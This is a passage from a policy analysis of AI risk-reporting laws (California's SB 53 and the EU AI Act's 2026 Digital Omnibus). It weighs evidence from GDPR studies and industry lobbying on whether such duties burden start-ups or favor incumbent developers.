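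*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave Google's app store, and that the rate at which new ones appeared fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but developers can't tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so the drop in new apps probably matters more.

Neither result transfers directly to risk reports. GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size and restricts what they may do with personal data, which for many apps means changing the product or how it makes money. SB 53 covers only a few companies and lets them sell the same models as before. The GDPR studies are better evidence about licensing, or about a law that limits models themselves, than about a duty to publish what a company already knows.

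One indirect effect of GDPR could still carry over to AI reporting rules. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after GDPR took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. Websites may have kept the large suppliers because they seemed legally safer. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with a long safety report over a smaller rival that isn't required to write one. But the market became less concentrated again later in 2018, so the study gives little evidence that large firms gain a lasting advantage.

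| Study | Comparison | Effect | Fit with AI risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen | French firms on either side of 50 employees | About 5.4% less innovation overall | Moderate for thresholds, weak for size of effect |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman | EU and US venture deals before and after GDPR | 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal | Weak |
| Janssen and colleagues | Apps before and after GDPR | A third of apps left; new entry halved | Weak |
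| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg | Websites' suppliers before and after GDPR | 15% fewer suppliers; 17% more concentration, which faded | Moderate for customers' choices |

### Do reporting rules protect incumbents?

Critics say that reporting laws protect leading developers, which already have lawyers, safety researchers and a framework, while newcomers have to pay for them out of smaller budgets. The Next Web made this objection to the federal rules that OpenAI requested in September 2026, and the 8% in the table above quantifies it.

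The Center for Data Innovation made a related complaint to the Commerce Department, saying that computing thresholds could burden open-source projects and still miss high-performing models (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). Lowering the threshold would catch more of those models but burden more projects, and raising it would do the reverse.

Defenders reply that the thresholds already spare small firms, and the legislative history of SB 53 supports them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups. The final law set it at $500 million. Supporters overstated this when they told the legislature that the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies". Small frontier developers still have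 the basic duties, though one employee could probably handle them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues more broadly that compliance would be a small fraction of development spending, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and they do it once or twice a year. Belfield adds that these companies already plan their training runs carefully and assess the risks, so sharing an assessment with the government would add little work. The argument about paperwork is convincing, though Belfield offers no cost data. It also depends on frontier training staying expensive. Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for rules based on computing power. If a company could build a dangerous model for $20 million, the full programme would take 40% of its budget.

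The largest developers' requests for regulation are ambiguous evidence. According to The Next Web, OpenAI opposed a California law, later pushed to toughen it, and now wants national rules. Defenders of reporting duties can argue that a company wouldn't ask for rules that seriously slowed it down. Critics can agree but add that it may want the rules to slow its competitors.

The industry is also divided. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups opposed SB 53. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally helps fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. According to The Next Web, his funding is consistent with OpenAI's support for some state laws if the company cares mainly about which states make the rules. But it is hard to reconcile with the theory that large AI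 companies want as much regulation as possible.

The argument that regulation favors incumbents is weak against states' current reporting duties, because a small frontier developer has little to file. It is stronger against some of OpenAI's proposals, such as independent assessment and mandatory evaluations before release, which cost far more than a report. Legislators who add those duties should scale them to a company's spending, which measures its resources better than revenue does.

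### What the EU simplified in 2026

The EU changed its AI Act in the summer of 2026, after years of complaints that it was too burdensome. The European Parliament passed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). They took effect in late July.

The main change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. Systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to missing technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. It states that these delays made compliance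 more burdensome than expected and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs, but it gives no figures.

European Parliament Research traces the problem to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards. A company preparing for the old deadline would have had to guess what the standards would require and perhaps redo the work later. The burden came from unclear instructions as well as from the duties themselves. California and New York could face the same problem, because nobody yet knows how detailed a framework has to be there.

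The omnibus also made some rules lighter:

- Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- A narrower definition of a safety component keeps AI used only for convenience or efficiency out of the high-risk category, unless its failure would endanger people.
- Machinery makers will mostly follow the EU's machinery rules instead of the AI Act.
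- More companies can use simplified documents, get priority access to regulatory sandboxes and benefit from lower caps on penalties.

The last of these extends relief for small businesses to a new group called small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines them as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Because either financial test is enough, the hypothetical laboratory that earns $30 million and spends $3 billion could qualify with 500 employees. The relief would apply mainly to any high-risk systems it sold.

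The omnibus did not change the reporting duties on the most capable models. It amends none of Articles 51 to 55 of the Act, which set out which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and what their providers must do. The AI Office's power to enforce these duties began on schedule in August. The Next Web's statement that Brussels had agreed to cut back the same kind of regime OpenAI was requesting fairly describes the rules for high-risk systems, but not the duties on frontier models.

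Under one amendment, the Commission can no longer approve the Code of Practice through a formal legal act that makes it valid throughout the EU. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate, and companies can rely on a code that passes. This changes little for companies that have signed. It also leaves an old uncertainty in place, because following the Code, unlike following an official European standard, does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

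The omnibus increased supervision of some large developers. The AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office will receive serious-incident reports on those systems and can recover its costs when it finds a breach. Developers may still prefer dealing with one office to dealing with 27 national authorities, and their costs could fall even as oversight becomes stricter.

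Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, says that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mostly gave itself more time. That is fair of the postponement, since most of the high-risk duties will take effect unchanged, but less fair of the narrower definitions and simplified documents, which will permanently spare some companies work. The omnibus provides no evidence on whether lighter reporting duties would speed up frontier AI, because it didn't lighten them.

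### Why the first year can't settle the question

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there is no good comparison group. Because the law also reaches developers outside California, researchers can't easily compare American frontier developers that must report with similar ones that don't. Comparing Europe with the United States is no better, because the two differ in access to capital, energy prices and much else, and American developers also sell in Europe.

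Spending on AI has kept rising, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the overall cost of frontier training is still increasing. This rules out a collapse in investment but not a smaller effect. Suppose a developer that spends $10 billion would have increased its spending by 60% without a reporting law and by 58% with one. The law would have reduced investment by $200 million, 25 times the price of the full programme, but outsiders would see only the 58% increase.

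A cost study that counts only staff hours would miss start-ups that people decided not to found because of reporting duties, as well as accidents that a report helped to prevent.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. States could ask developers how many hours each report took and publish the totals, much as NHTSA publishes its own estimates. Developers could record how long paperwork delayed the release of a finished model, separately from the time they spent fixing problems found in testing. Researchers could also check whether unusually many models are trained with just under 10^26 operations, much as French firms cluster at 49 workers, just below the threshold of 50 for many labor rules. But developers would have to disclose their training compute, which SB 53 doesn't require.
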